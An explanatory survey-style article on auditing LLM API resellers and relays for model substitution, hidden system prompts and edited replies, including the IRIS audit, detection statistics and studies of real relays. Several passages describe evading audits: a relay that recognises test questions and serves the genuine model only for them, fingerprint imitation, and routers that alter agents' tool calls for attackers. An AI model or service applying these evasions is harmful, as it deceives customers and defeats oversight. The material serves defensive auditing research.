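On the day of the audit, Parikh also sent ten Maverick requests through OpenRouter's default routing, without choosing a host, and four came back with Gemma 4's token counts. A builder who used the default routing that day could have collected a dataset in which Gemma 4 wrote a large share of the answers attributed to Maverick.

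The other three exceptions are less serious or less certain. An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2, but other hosts' K2.5 also matched K2 when Parikh switched off its reasoning. The host had probably switched off reasoning too, which is tampering with a setting rather than substituting a model. An endpoint sold as Mistral Small 3.2 matched a newer Mistral model in two of three runs. The endpoint was Mistral's own API, so if the company had reassigned the old name to a newer release, the change would be a developer's update.

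The last one, sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B in the first run and Grok 4.5 in the next two. It never matched DeepSeek V4 Flash, so there is fair evidence that it was not serving that model in its usual form, but almost no evidence of what it was serving.

### Why 4 in 96 is not comparable with 11 in 24

The mismatch rate was about 11 times higher among shadow-API endpoints (11 of 24) than in Parikh's audit of a disclosed aggregator (4 of 96), but the audits covered different kinds of models, so the gap doesn't show that disclosed aggregators are that much safer. Parikh tested only open-weight models, where a host that swaps one saves only the difference in running costs. Shadow APIs mostly resell proprietary models, which they have to buy or steal access to. In the relay tests in *KBF*, 6 of 11 Claude endpoints failed, compared with 1 of 8 for the open-weight models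 GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which suggests that the kind of model matters considerably.

The audits also differ in what counts as a failure. An endpoint passes Parikh's main test if the named model is the best match among 94, even if its answers are unusual for that model. His stricter test compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model and flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints. His reference answers also came from OpenRouter, so if most hosts altered a model in the same way, his reference profile for that model would include the alteration. Zhang and colleagues took their references from the developers.

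Zhang and colleagues' 24 endpoints belonged to only three resellers, so one bad supplier could account for several mismatches. Disclosed routing probably makes substitution rarer, since Parikh could find the host responsible and report it to OpenRouter, but these two figures are not enough to estimate by how much.

### Missing models, mixed profiles and near relatives

All these methods name a model from a list of candidates, which may not include the right one. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers from five models but left out Grok, then gave it Grok's answers. It attributed 82.8 percent of them to ChatGPT. Pasquini and colleagues added a separate check for models missing from their library, and it was right about 82 percent of the time. Parikh has not tested whether his scores can reveal a missing model.

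The reference profiles may also contain answers from the wrong model. Parikh collected his through OpenRouter's default routing, so some of his "Maverick" answers could have come from the Gemma endpoint. He estimated that share at 0.5 percent. For Mistral Small 3.2, the share from the mismatched endpoint was 17 percent. When he rebuilt the profiles using only hosts that had passed, all four exceptions still failed, and 90 of the 91 endpoints he could recheck still passed. A builder whose only access is through a relay could not make this correction and might record a substitute's answers as the genuine model's fingerprint.

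Related models pose a different problem, because the distance between two models' answers does not reliably show whether they share an origin. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base model for it. Bruckner found that its answers were 0.141 from those of Alibaba's open Qwen3 235B, almost exactly the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers. In Parikh's data, the two models are each other's nearest neighbours. These results make a shared origin plausible but do not prove it. A large distance does not rule out a shared origin either. Nvidia built a Nemotron model on Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found it closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

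LLMmap had its lowest accuracy, about 85 percent, on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, mainly because it confused the model with fine-tuned copies such as Smaug.

### When only the dataset is left

Once a reseller has closed or changed supplier, the builder can no longer put new questions to the model that produced the data. The only remaining evidence is the 100,000 stored answers.

Ordinary answers contain a strong signal of which model wrote them. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each. It correctly identified the source of a single unseen answer 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Much of the signal is in the choice of words, since accuracy was still 88.9 percent after the team shuffled the words of every answer. In a similar test on smaller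 open models, the classifier also worked on answers to prompts from other collections.

Models from the same family were again harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 59.8 percent among four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. This comparison is the relevant one if a reseller has swapped a large model for a small one from the same family.

Thousands of rows make it easier to identify a dataset's main source, because individual errors average out. They help less with identifying the source of a single row. At 97.1 percent accuracy, the classifier would attribute about 2,900 rows to other models in a 100,000-row dataset that came entirely from the named model.

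Builders often rephrase or clean their data, and studies disagree about how well a classifier can then identify the source model. Sun and colleagues still reached 91.4 percent accuracy after another model paraphrased the answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested financial-risk text from seven models. His classifier reached 98.7 percent on the originals, 53.1 percent after paraphrasing and 29.0 percent after a model rewrote the text in the style of company filings. The results differ mostly because Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on paraphrased text, whereas Armstrong trained his only on originals. When he added examples of each kind of rewriting to the training data, a similar classifier scored above 99 percent. A builder who knows how the text was rewritten can therefore identify the source far more reliably than one who does not.

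The builder also cannot rely on the classifier to flag uncertain cases. Armstrong allowed it to return several candidates, or none, when the evidence was unclear. On the restyled text, it still returned a single wrong name for 41 percent of passages, and for 86 percent of passages from the worst-affected model.

Training such a classifier takes many answers from every candidate model, preferably to similar prompts. If the developer has since withdrawn the version the builder paid for, nobody can collect answers from it.

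### Tracing the teacher through a student

Sometimes the dataset is gone as well and only the student model remains. The student's answers still show patterns learned from its teacher. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another copy on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two students' answers apart 98.9 percent of the time.

Identifying an unknown teacher from its student is harder. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained small GPT-2 students on the outputs of five candidate teachers. Comparing the wording of students and teachers barely helped. Comparing sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective-noun-verb, identified the teacher 51 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the task, against 20 percent by chance.

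Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do much better by also using a version of the student from before the training. They give each candidate teacher's answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score

$$f = \ell_R(x, y) - \ell_S(x, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per token (lower means the model finds the text more probable), $R$ is the earlier version and $S$ is the student. Suppose one candidate writes simple text with a loss of 1.0 both before and after training, while another's text goes from 1.6 to 1.3. The student still finds the first candidate's text more probable, but only the second's has become more probable, so the second is the likelier teacher.

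In a controlled test, this method identified the right teacher among four candidates for all 19 student models. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. The signal appeared after only 32 training examples. The method needs token probabilities from the student and its earlier version but only text from the candidate teachers, so builders can apply it to their own students.

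The method's failures are relevant to resold data. It identified the teacher for only two of four students when the teacher had worked under highly customised instructions that the auditors did not know about. A reseller's hidden system prompt might conceal a teacher in the same way. The method also failed on all the DeepSeek-R1 students, which were trained on R1's full reasoning, when the auditors could see only R1's final answers. In the controlled test, it had no trouble with Llama 3.3, which writes no separate reasoning.

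The method is also less reliable when the true teacher may be missing from the list of candidates. Rawat and colleagues set a minimum lead that the top candidate must have before the method names it, then removed the true teacher from the list. When they had set the minimum lead using other students of the same teacher, the method correctly named no teacher for all 19 students. When they had not calibrated it on that teacher, the method named a wrong teacher for five students.

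## Partial substitution and why a passed audit can mislead

Most methods for identifying a model assume that one model wrote all the answers, but a reseller can switch models from one request to the next. If it sends 30 percent of requests to a substitute that costs a tenth as much, it cuts its model costs by 27 percent, and 70 percent of the answers still come from the named model. The reseller may not mean to deceive anyone. Cai and colleagues mention that a provider might reroute requests because the named model is overloaded. Either way, the builder gets 100,000 answers from two models, all labeled with the same model name.

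### How a small share hides

Let $P$ be the genuine model's distribution of answers, $R$ the substitute's, and $e$ the share of requests that go to the substitute. If the reseller picks those requests at random, the customer sees the mixture

$$Q_e(y \mid x) = (1-e)\,P(y \mid x) + e\,R(y \mid x).$$

Suppose an auditor measures the share of answers that have some property, such as being correct. If that share is $g$ for the genuine model and $r$ for the substitute, and a fraction $e$ of the answers come from the substitute, the expected share is $(1-e)g + er$. This differs from $g$ by $e(r-g)$, so the gap is proportional to $e$. Chance variation in the measured share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a gap a tenth as large takes roughly 100 times as many answers. In general, the required sample grows as $1/e^2$. This is probably why the equality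 test lost its power in Cai and colleagues' experiment when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy.

Take a set of questions that the genuine model answers correctly 98 percent of the time and the substitute 30 percent. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute, the endpoint's score is $0.9 \times 98 + 0.1 \times 30 = 91.2$ percent. For a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the number of answers needed from each side is about

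$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0) + p_e(1-p_e)\bigr]}{(p_0 - p_e)^2},$$

where $p_0$ is the genuine score and $p_e$ the endpoint's. With 0.98 and 0.912, this gives 170 answers per side. If the reseller diverts only 1 percent of requests, the endpoint scores 97.32 percent and the auditor needs about 7,750 per side. At 0.1 percent it would take about 680,000, nearly seven times as many answers as the dataset contains.

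The formula's normal approximation is rough here because the genuine model would get only three or four of the 170 questions wrong. A standard correction raises the required sample from 170 to about 200. Reducing the diverted share from 10 percent to 1 percent multiplies the required sample by 46 rather than 100, because at 10 percent the diverted answers also make the endpoint's score more variable.

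The auditor can do better if the substitute often gives answers that the genuine model practically never gives, since one such answer is then enough. If a share $q$ of the substitute's answers are of this kind, the number of requests needed to see at least one, with a chance $\delta$ of missing them all, is about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{e\,q}.$$

With $q$ at 50 percent and $\delta$ at 5 percent, this means 60 requests for a 10 percent share and 600 for a 1 percent share. The number of requests now grows as $1/e$. But the auditor must be sure that the genuine model doesn't give such answers too. To keep the false alarm rate under 5 percent over 600 requests, fewer than one in 12,000 of the genuine model's answers can be of this kind, and confirming that takes about 36,000 reference answers with none among them.

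### IRIS

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents IRIS, an audit designed to detect partial substitution, estimate the share of requests diverted and name the substitute, all from the same set of answers. It needs only the text an endpoint returns. Like Bruckner's method, it relies on language models being bad at producing random output. The auditor repeatedly sends the same request, such as one for 16 random zeros and ones or eight random digits.

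Before querying the suspect endpoint, the auditor collects around 100 answers to each request from the official model and from each possible substitute. A program converts each answer into a list of up to 179 numbers that measure features such as how often each digit appears, how often one digit follows another, and how long the runs are. A classifier trained on these lists estimates the probability that a given model wrote an answer. An answer counts as a "tell" if the estimated probability that the official model wrote it falls below a threshold. The auditor sets this threshold so that only a few percent of genuine answers count as tells.

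The auditor now knows how often the genuine model produces a tell (rate $a$) and how often each candidate does (rate $q$). From these rates, IRIS calculates how many queries are needed to catch a chosen minimum share of substituted responses with a chosen reliability, and fixes that number in advance. The builder therefore knows the audit's cost before paying for it, and can't keep querying until the result looks suspicious.

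The audit itself is a matter of counting. If a share $f$ of the suspect's answers are tells, the estimate of the diverted share is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{f - a}{q - a}.$$

Suppose the genuine model produces a tell in 5 percent of answers and the substitute in 55 percent. An endpoint serving only the genuine model would give about four tells in 80 answers. If the suspect endpoint gives 16, then $f$ is 20 percent and the estimated share of substituted answers is $0.15/0.50$, or 30 percent. If the substitute isn't in the library, $q$ is unknown. Setting it to 1, the highest possible value, gives a lower bound of about 16 percent.

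To test this, the experimenters mixed real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter, so they knew the true share in each case. They did not catch any real gateway diverting traffic. The 17 models make 272 ordered pairs of a named model and a substitute, and IRIS set aside 54 pairs as too hard to tell apart. With 80 queries, it raised an alarm on the rest this often:

| Share diverted | Substitute in the library | Substitute unknown |
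|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% | 32% |
| 20% | 67% | 61% |
| 30% | 85% | 78% |
| 50% | 96% | 91% |

A reseller who diverts a tenth of the requests would therefore pass the audit about 70 percent of the time, even though 10,000 of the builder's 100,000 rows would come from the wrong model.

The detection rates behind these averages vary widely between pairs. At a 30 percent share, IRIS detected Llama 3.1 8B substituted for GPT-4o-mini 95 percent of the time, but it never detected GPT-4o-mini substituted for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 54 excluded pairs include closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3, and named models whose random strings aren't distinctive, such as GPT-4.1. If these pairs are counted as failures, IRIS reliably detected substitution at a 30 percent share for about half of all pairs.

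The estimates of the diverted share were accurate on average. True shares of 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent produced mean estimates of 11.0, 20.4, 30.3 and 50.1 percent. A single audit is much less precise. In the example with 16 tells, chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 9 percentage points in either direction.

The false alarm rate averaged 1.7 percent but reached 56 percent for one pair, because the sample of genuine answers used to set the expected rate happened to contain no tells. A more cautious version of the test lowered the average to 0.65 percent and the worst case to 39 percent, but it also lowered the detection rate at a 30 percent share from 85 to 78 percent.

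IRIS's query budget can be unreliable. In one check, IRIS set its own number of queries, 112 on average, to detect a 30 percent substituted share at least 90 percent of the time. It met that target for only 17.8 percent of the pairs it had classified as feasible. The experimenters attribute this to calibration on about 33 answers per pair, so a builder who collected more reference answers would probably get better results.

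The paper also reports that a typical pair needs only 64 queries at a 5 percent share and 32 at 10 percent, which seems to conflict with the table. Those smaller numbers come from measuring how well the scores rank diverted batches above honest ones, without a fixed false alarm rate. The table shows how the audit performed when it had to give a verdict, so it is the better guide for a builder.

### Other tests at low shares

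For an open-weight teacher, the likelihood method in *API-TAIL* is much more sensitive, and it works on ordinary prompts. When a tenth of the answers to 200 requests were swapped, the median detection rate was 99 percent across 16 combinations of substitute and test setup. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replaced Qwen3.8-27B for only 5 percent of the answers to ordinary user requests, the method detected the substitution 94 percent of the time.

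The previous release of the same Qwen model was harder to detect. At a 10 percent share, the method caught it 69 percent of the time when the answers came from one host and never when they came from the developer's own platform. With answers from that platform, even a 25 percent share and 400 requests gave a detection rate of only 7 percent. More queries didn't help there. The $1/e^2$ rule applies only when the test can tell the two models apart, so it doesn't guarantee that a large enough audit will succeed.

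For proprietary models, *KBF* reports the smallest share of diverted traffic that its factual questions detected at least 95 percent of the time. With one round of questions, this share was 34 percent when Kimi K2 replaced Claude Opus and 75 percent when GLM-5 replaced Claude Sonnet. A second round lowered the figures to 23 and 55 percent. A relay could therefore send half of its Sonnet traffic to GLM-5 without the test reliably detecting it. Wu and colleagues, using similar questions, also found that a related model could answer a substantial share of requests and still pass.

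Researchers have also shown that a weaker model can imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint doesn't prove which model the reseller is using, even when the same model answers every request.

### When the routing changes

An audit shows only how the endpoint behaved on the day it was tested. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days after their first round. Nine showed a difference from the official model in both rounds, 19 in neither, five only in the first, and two only in the second.

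Some of this was noise. Three of the five lost flags were based on gaps of less than 9 percentage points, close to the threshold, and one of them would not have been flagged in the first round if both rounds had used the same statistical correction. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often a flag would change between two samples from the official service.

One change was too large to dismiss in this way. A relay that charged the official price for GPT-6 Astra slightly outscored the official service in the first round but scored 25 points lower in the second. Some of its answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and Super Bowl LX had not happened yet, while other answers to the same questions were right. This is consistent with the relay sending some requests to a model with older knowledge, though Wu and colleagues could not identify that model. A builder who audited the relay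 in the first week of October and started a long job because it passed might have collected part of the dataset from that older model.

Established hosts change what they serve too. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. All but three involved open-weight models, where a customer might expect the most stability. When the researchers asked two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius, about the changes, neither would give details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly. An audit done before such a change no longer describes the endpoint, even if the change was not a substitution.

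An auditor can keep testing, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) keeps these chances from adding up by using e-values, which work like a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new batch of answers at odds that would be fair if the endpoint were unchanged. If it is unchanged, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks. The IRIS experiments applied a test of this type to mixtures in which the substitute had a 30 percent share. For two substitutes that the test could tell apart from the named model, it raised the alarm after an average of 28 and 68 queries.

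A relay might also divert requests in bursts, for instance when its supply of genuine accounts runs low. In an IRIS simulation, Llama 3.1 8B replaced GPT-4o-mini on 30 percent of requests. With 80 queries, the substitution was detected in nearly every case when the relay decided independently whether to divert each request, but in only 77 percent of cases when it diverted them in bursts averaging 16 requests. A short audit could fall entirely between bursts. The builder can reduce this risk by spreading the test questions over the whole job.

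### A relay that recognises the audit

The reseller considered so far chooses which requests to divert without regard to their content. Cai and colleagues describe one that compares each prompt with known benchmark questions, sends any match to the genuine model, and sends the rest to the cheap one. It could also divert fewer requests whenever it sees signs of an audit.

Suppose a builder audits a relay with 500 test questions, then orders 100,000 answers for a dataset. The relay could serve the genuine model for every test question and a substitute for the dataset. It can easily spot the dataset job by the same signs that developers use to look for distillation.

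In the mixture formula, $e$ now depends on the request, and is 0 for the test questions and 1 for the data. The audit correctly estimates that the relay diverted none of the test questions, but the builder wrongly applies that result to the dataset. Sending 5,000 test questions or using a more sensitive test would make no difference, because the answers to the test questions do come from the named model. Nobody knows whether any relay behaves like this, and an audit built from recognisable test questions could not detect it.

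A request for 16 random bits is easy to recognise as a test, so IRIS tested how well rewording would hide it. A simple classifier flagged all 13 plain requests for random output and three of four disguised ones. A second filter, which looked for bare strings of zeros and ones in the answers, missed the test when the prompt asked for the bits inside a made-up line from a device log. Eight answers in that form were still enough to tell five commercial models apart. According to IRIS, the main open threat is a relay that can recognise what a request is for, however it is worded.

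They also suggest asking for a short random string at the start of the answer to a real task. The relay would then have to recognise the test inside an ordinary request. But a dataset builder would have to strip the string from every answer, and the extra instruction might change the rest of the answer.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) addresses the same gap with a method that requires the provider's cooperation. The provider must commit to a record of the model's internal activity before it learns what the auditor will check, so it can't run the genuine model just for the check. A relay that only forwards text can't supply this record.

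### Checks hidden in the job

If the relay can't tell which requests are checks, it can't treat them differently. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, work out how many hidden checks an auditor needs. Suppose a server cheats on a share $\alpha$ of requests and a check exposes a bad answer with probability $d$, without ever accusing a good one. For the chance of missing the cheating altogether to be $\eta$, the number of checks is

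$$N = \frac{\log \eta}{\log(1 - \alpha d)}.$$

If the server cheats on 10 percent of requests, each bad answer has a 1 percent chance of being exposed, and the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of missing the cheating, $N$ is about 3,000, whether the server handles a hundred thousand requests or a billion. If it cheats on 1 percent, $N$ is about 30,000. In Guo and colleagues' system, the server must supply a cryptographic proof of how it computed each checked answer. Only whoever runs the model can produce that proof, so a relay that resells Claude can't supply it to a builder. The system also assumes that the server can't distinguish an auditor from a customer, but the relay in the thought experiment can.

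A builder can get part of the benefit without any cooperation by choosing the checks after the answers arrive. Once the relay has delivered all 100,000 rows, the builder picks 1,000 at random, sends the same prompts and settings to the official endpoint, and compares the two sets of answers. The relay could not have treated those rows differently, because the builder had not chosen them yet. The official answers would cost $27.50 at the illustrative prices used earlier, which is 1 percent of the official price of the whole job.

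This would expose the relay in the thought experiment if its substitute differed measurably from the named model on the builder's own prompts. It would also catch many partial substitutions. If some property appeared in 98 percent of one model's rows and 30 percent of the other's, comparing 1,000 answers per side would detect a substituted share of about 3 percent with 80 percent power. Most datasets have no property that separates the models so clearly, so the smallest detectable share would be higher. The comparison also requires that the official model still be the version the builder ordered.

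Small or selective changes would usually go undetected. Suppose the relay altered only the 50 rows that mention a particular company. A random sample of 1,000 rows would have a 39 percent chance of including at least one of them, and an altered row would probably look like ordinary variation. A builder who suspected a particular topic could check every row on it, but few builders would know which topic to suspect. Changing so few rows would have little effect on a student's general ability, but it could matter if somebody had written those rows to plant a trait.

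## Added instructions and edited replies around a genuine model

A reseller can also change a dataset without replacing the teacher model. The builder orders $u \sim E_v(p, \theta)$ but receives

$$u' = g(\tilde{u}), \qquad \tilde{u} \sim E_v(p', \theta'),$$

where $p'$ and $\theta'$ are the prompt and settings that actually reached the model, and $g$ is whatever happened to the reply on its way back. The row is sound only if $p' = p$, $\theta' = \theta$ and $g$ returns the text unchanged.

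Suppose the builder's system prompt asks for accurate answers of at most two paragraphs, and the relay puts several thousand tokens of instructions for a programming assistant in front of it. The genuine model may then answer the question about autumn leaves in one short sentence, or decline because the question isn't about code.

### Deliberate changes and by-products

A relay can add instructions unintentionally. If it shares out subscriptions to a coding product, it may send each request through that product, which adds its built-in instructions. The documentation of api-relay-audit, an open-source tool for checking relays, gives the example of 3,200 hidden tokens that tell the model to behave as "Kiro", a coding product, instead of Claude.

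Instructions of this kind can change a model's answers a great deal. For the blog post *We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT*, the slide-software company Tosea.ai captured the built-in instructions of two coding programs, OpenAI's Codex (3,252 tokens) and Anthropic's Claude Code (6,651 tokens), and placed them before questions to GPT-5.5 that called for one-word answers. With Claude Code's instructions, the model named blue as its random colour 40 times out of 40, although its answer normally varied. Across four such questions, these instructions shifted the distribution of answers by 0.462, almost the same as the median difference of 0.463 that Bruckner found between different models on the same scale. Codex's instructions shifted it by 0.161.

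Length alone affected one of the two models tested. About 3,240 tokens of meaningless filler shifted GPT-5.5's output by 0.355 but GPT-4o-mini's by 0.066. The samples are small and come from a vendor's blog, and a one-word random choice is probably much easier to disturb than a factual explanation. Even so, a fingerprint test could easily mistake a genuine model behind a coding product for a different one.

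Format conversion and caching cause other unintended changes. When Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays, one streamed its reply in fragments although the request had asked for a complete reply, and another returned answers with tags around the model's reasoning. A program that doesn't check for these faults could store only part of a streamed answer, or leave stray tags in the training data and teach the student model to write them. If a relay saves money by returning stored replies, a builder who asks the same question eight times for variety may get eight copies of one answer.

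Intent matters for blame, and for whether a relay would correct the problem once a customer complained, but not for what the student learns.

### Twenty relays, two models

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues compared 20 relays, numbered R01 to R20, with the official services for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Ten relays charged less than the developers, and ten charged the same or more.

The team found candidate relays through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches, so the sample was not random. For most of the sample, it accepted only relays that had an English interface, took cards or PayPal, and required a deposit of no more than $15. It sent every request from the United States. The results are therefore weak evidence about the Taobao shops that serve customers in China.

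To compare answers, the team started with 96 questions about recent events, obscure knowledge and difficult tasks. For each model, it kept 25 questions that the official service usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. It asked each relay and the official service each of these questions five times. A relay failed if its accuracy differed from the official service's by more than chance would readily explain.

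Seven of the ten cheap relays failed for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten ($p = 0.07$). When a relay had to fail under four ways of scoring to be counted, the totals were seven and one ($p = 0.02$). But the team added this stricter count after the main test had missed the usual 5 percent threshold, and warns against treating the smaller $p$-value as stronger evidence.

R20's "Opus 5" answered 41 percent of the questions correctly and R11's 42 percent, while Anthropic's own service scored 99 or 100 percent. When the team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six relays failed again, including R11 and R20. The second round could include only nine of the cheap relays. Six of those nine failed, compared with two of the other ten relays, and the p-value was again 0.07.

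To see what such a test can detect, the team mixed official answers with answers from the cheaper models and ran the comparison on 1,000 simulated relays per mixture. The table shows the percentage of relays that failed for each share of answers replaced.

| Named model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
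| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1 | 54.2 | 99.5 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0.0 | 4.0 | 77.7 | 100 |

Luna is hard to detect partly because its knowledge is more recent than Astra's, so questions about recent events do not separate the two. None of the simulations without substitution failed. The figures are optimistic because the team chose the questions using the same substitute answers it later mixed in.

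This calibration covers only substitution. Nobody ran an equivalent one for hidden prompts, but the team's pilot gave a hint of their effect. An early version of the team's prompt told the model to refuse explicitly if it did not know the answer. The official Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 questions correctly with that instruction and 20 of 40 without it. A relay that added a similar instruction would fail the comparison badly even though it served the genuine model.

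Two relays could have been serving the real Opus 5, since their replies suggest other causes for their lower accuracy. In the second round, R12's Opus refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, whereas Anthropic's refused one, and the accuracy gap disappeared once the team excluded refusals. Someone who bought answers from R12 to build a dataset could have found that a fifth of them were refusals. R10's Opus scored 78 percent against an official 97 percent, and its replies mentioned disabled tools, as if the model were running inside a coding product.

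### Thousands of extra input tokens

Input token counts can help detect hidden text, because the same request to the same model should always produce the same count. In the second round, Wu and colleagues compared the relays' counts with the official ones. For one question that OpenAI counted as 36 tokens, R01 and R20 reported 4,416 and R11 reported 4,418. All three listed 4,224 of these as cached. R08 reported 4,216 extra cached tokens on its GPT-6 Astra requests. At R10, the median surplus for Opus was about 59,500 tokens, most of them cached.

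A hidden system prompt would produce this pattern. It would come at the start of every request, have the same length each time, and stay in the developer's cache between requests, unlike a customer's changing questions. The size is also plausible, since it falls between the sizes of the two coding programs' instructions that Tosea.ai captured.

But the relay writes the usage figures, so it could add a constant to every count without sending any extra text to the model. Six relays let customers read their account balance, and at all six the charges matched the reported usage to the cent. R11, the only one of the six with a large surplus, charged for the extra tokens, but it could have done so whether or not it sent them to the model.

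R11's prices give some reason to think the prompt was real. For GPT-6 Astra, R11 charged $1.50 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.15 per million cached ones. If R11 had invented tokens to raise its income, it could have reported them as ordinary and earned ten times as much from them. But R11 might have passed on figures that a supplier had invented.

The extra cost to a customer is modest in either case. At R11's prices, 100,000 examples with 500 input and 1,000 output tokens each would cost $825, and a surplus of this size on every request would add about $87. Any added instructions matter more to a dataset builder than the money, because nobody outside the relay knows what they contain.

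Tosea.ai found a smaller surplus, of about 1,447 tokens, at a relay that it did not name. This didn't match the length of Codex's or Claude Code's instructions, so the company concluded that the relay had probably written its own prompt. But the company also says that lighter coding programs such as Aider and OpenCode have instructions of 1,300 to 1,600 tokens, so the surplus could equally come from one of those, and its length alone is weak evidence either way.

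All five relays with large surpluses in the October tests were among the six that failed the accuracy comparison in both rounds, but hidden prompts explain the wrong answers poorly. R08 reported its large surplus on Astra requests, and its Astra answers in that round were almost exactly as accurate as OpenAI's. Its Opus answers were 18 percentage points less accurate than Anthropic's, with only 734 extra tokens. R01's Opus answers were 26 points less accurate, and the paper lists no surplus for them. Some of these relays may have added prompts for one model and swapped another.

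### Added prompts on open-weight endpoints

For an open-weight model, an auditor can calculate the expected token count without an official service, because the program that divides text into tokens is public. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44 percent reported a different count from the one the official format should give.

An unexpected token count does not always indicate a hidden prompt. Some endpoints reported fewer tokens than expected, and others gave counts that changed from call to call. Nine reported a constant surplus, but at five of those it was a single token, which is more likely to be a quirk of formatting than an instruction. The largest surplus was 25 tokens, on an endpoint for Llama 3.2 3B, which is enough for a sentence or two but far less than the thousands the relays added.

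Small additions can still cause an equality test to reject a genuine model. Wang and colleagues added one of three system prompts to five small open models, without changing the weights or settings, and compared each model with itself running without a system prompt. Every rejection in the table below is therefore a false positive for substitution.

| Added system prompt | Equality test | Rank test | LLMmap, adapted | AgentProv |
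|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 67% | 53% | 20% | 7% |

AgentProv, the team's own method, compares models by their choice of tools rather than the wording of their answers. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as four functions for creating a calendar event, and records which one it chooses. Models differ in these choices, apparently because of how their developers trained them to use tools. With 20 such situations and 50 choices in each, the method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models. A short system prompt seldom changes which tool a model tends to choose, though a longer one can. When the team added an agent framework's instructions to six models,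 AgentProv wrongly rejected two of them, the equality test rejected four, and the rank test rejected all six.

Fifteen trials on small models cannot give a reliable error rate for large commercial ones. The team's audit of nine live endpoints is even harder to interpret, because only the hosts knew what the endpoints were running. The equality test rejected all five endpoints with extra tokens, which looks like the same mistake, but it also rejected three of the four without any, so extra prompts alone cannot explain most of its rejections. AgentProv accepted seven of the nine and rejected the endpoint with 25 extra tokens.

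A dataset builder would do well to run both AgentProv and an equality test on text. An endpoint that passes AgentProv is probably serving the right model, but the method is designed to ignore small prompt changes that could alter 100,000 written answers. If the same endpoint fails the equality test, the cause is probably something around the model, such as added instructions or edited replies. AgentProv works only on endpoints that support tools.

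### Altered tool calls

Both kinds of test look for broad differences between two sets of answers, so a reseller that edits one reply in a thousand would barely change the results of either. Researchers have therefore looked for edits directly, mostly in software agents. An agent acts through tool calls, which are short structured commands that the model writes and the user's computer carries out.

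Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, studied 428 routers, their term for relays and similar services. They bought access to 28 on Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and independent web shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones changed tool calls to serve an attacker. Two of the nine did so only under particular conditions, so a short test could have missed them.

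Wu and colleagues confirmed no injected content in 3,332 replies from their relays. They asked for code and set-up instructions, then screened the replies for unexpected software packages, web addresses, commands and encoded text. Automatic filters flagged about a hundred candidates over the two rounds, and the researchers judged all of them harmless.

The two results are compatible because the 3,332 replies came from only about 20 relays, and extra replies from an honest relay do not improve the chance of catching a dishonest one. If 2.1 percent of relays tamper, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, the chance that none of 20 does is $(1 - 0.021)^{20}$, or about 65 percent. At the rate for paid routers alone, one in 28, it is about 48 percent. Zero out of 20 would be compatible with a true share as high as 14 percent. Wu and colleagues' upper limit of 0.09 percent applies to replies and assumes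 that each was an independent trial.

The methods also differed. Liu and colleagues ran a working coding agent through each router and executed its commands in an isolated environment, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), which draws on the study's full text. Wu and colleagues sent single requests and executed no commands, so their test would not have triggered a relay that attacks only working agents. Most routers in the larger study were free services from Chinese-language communities, and the smaller study's inclusion criteria would have ruled these services out.

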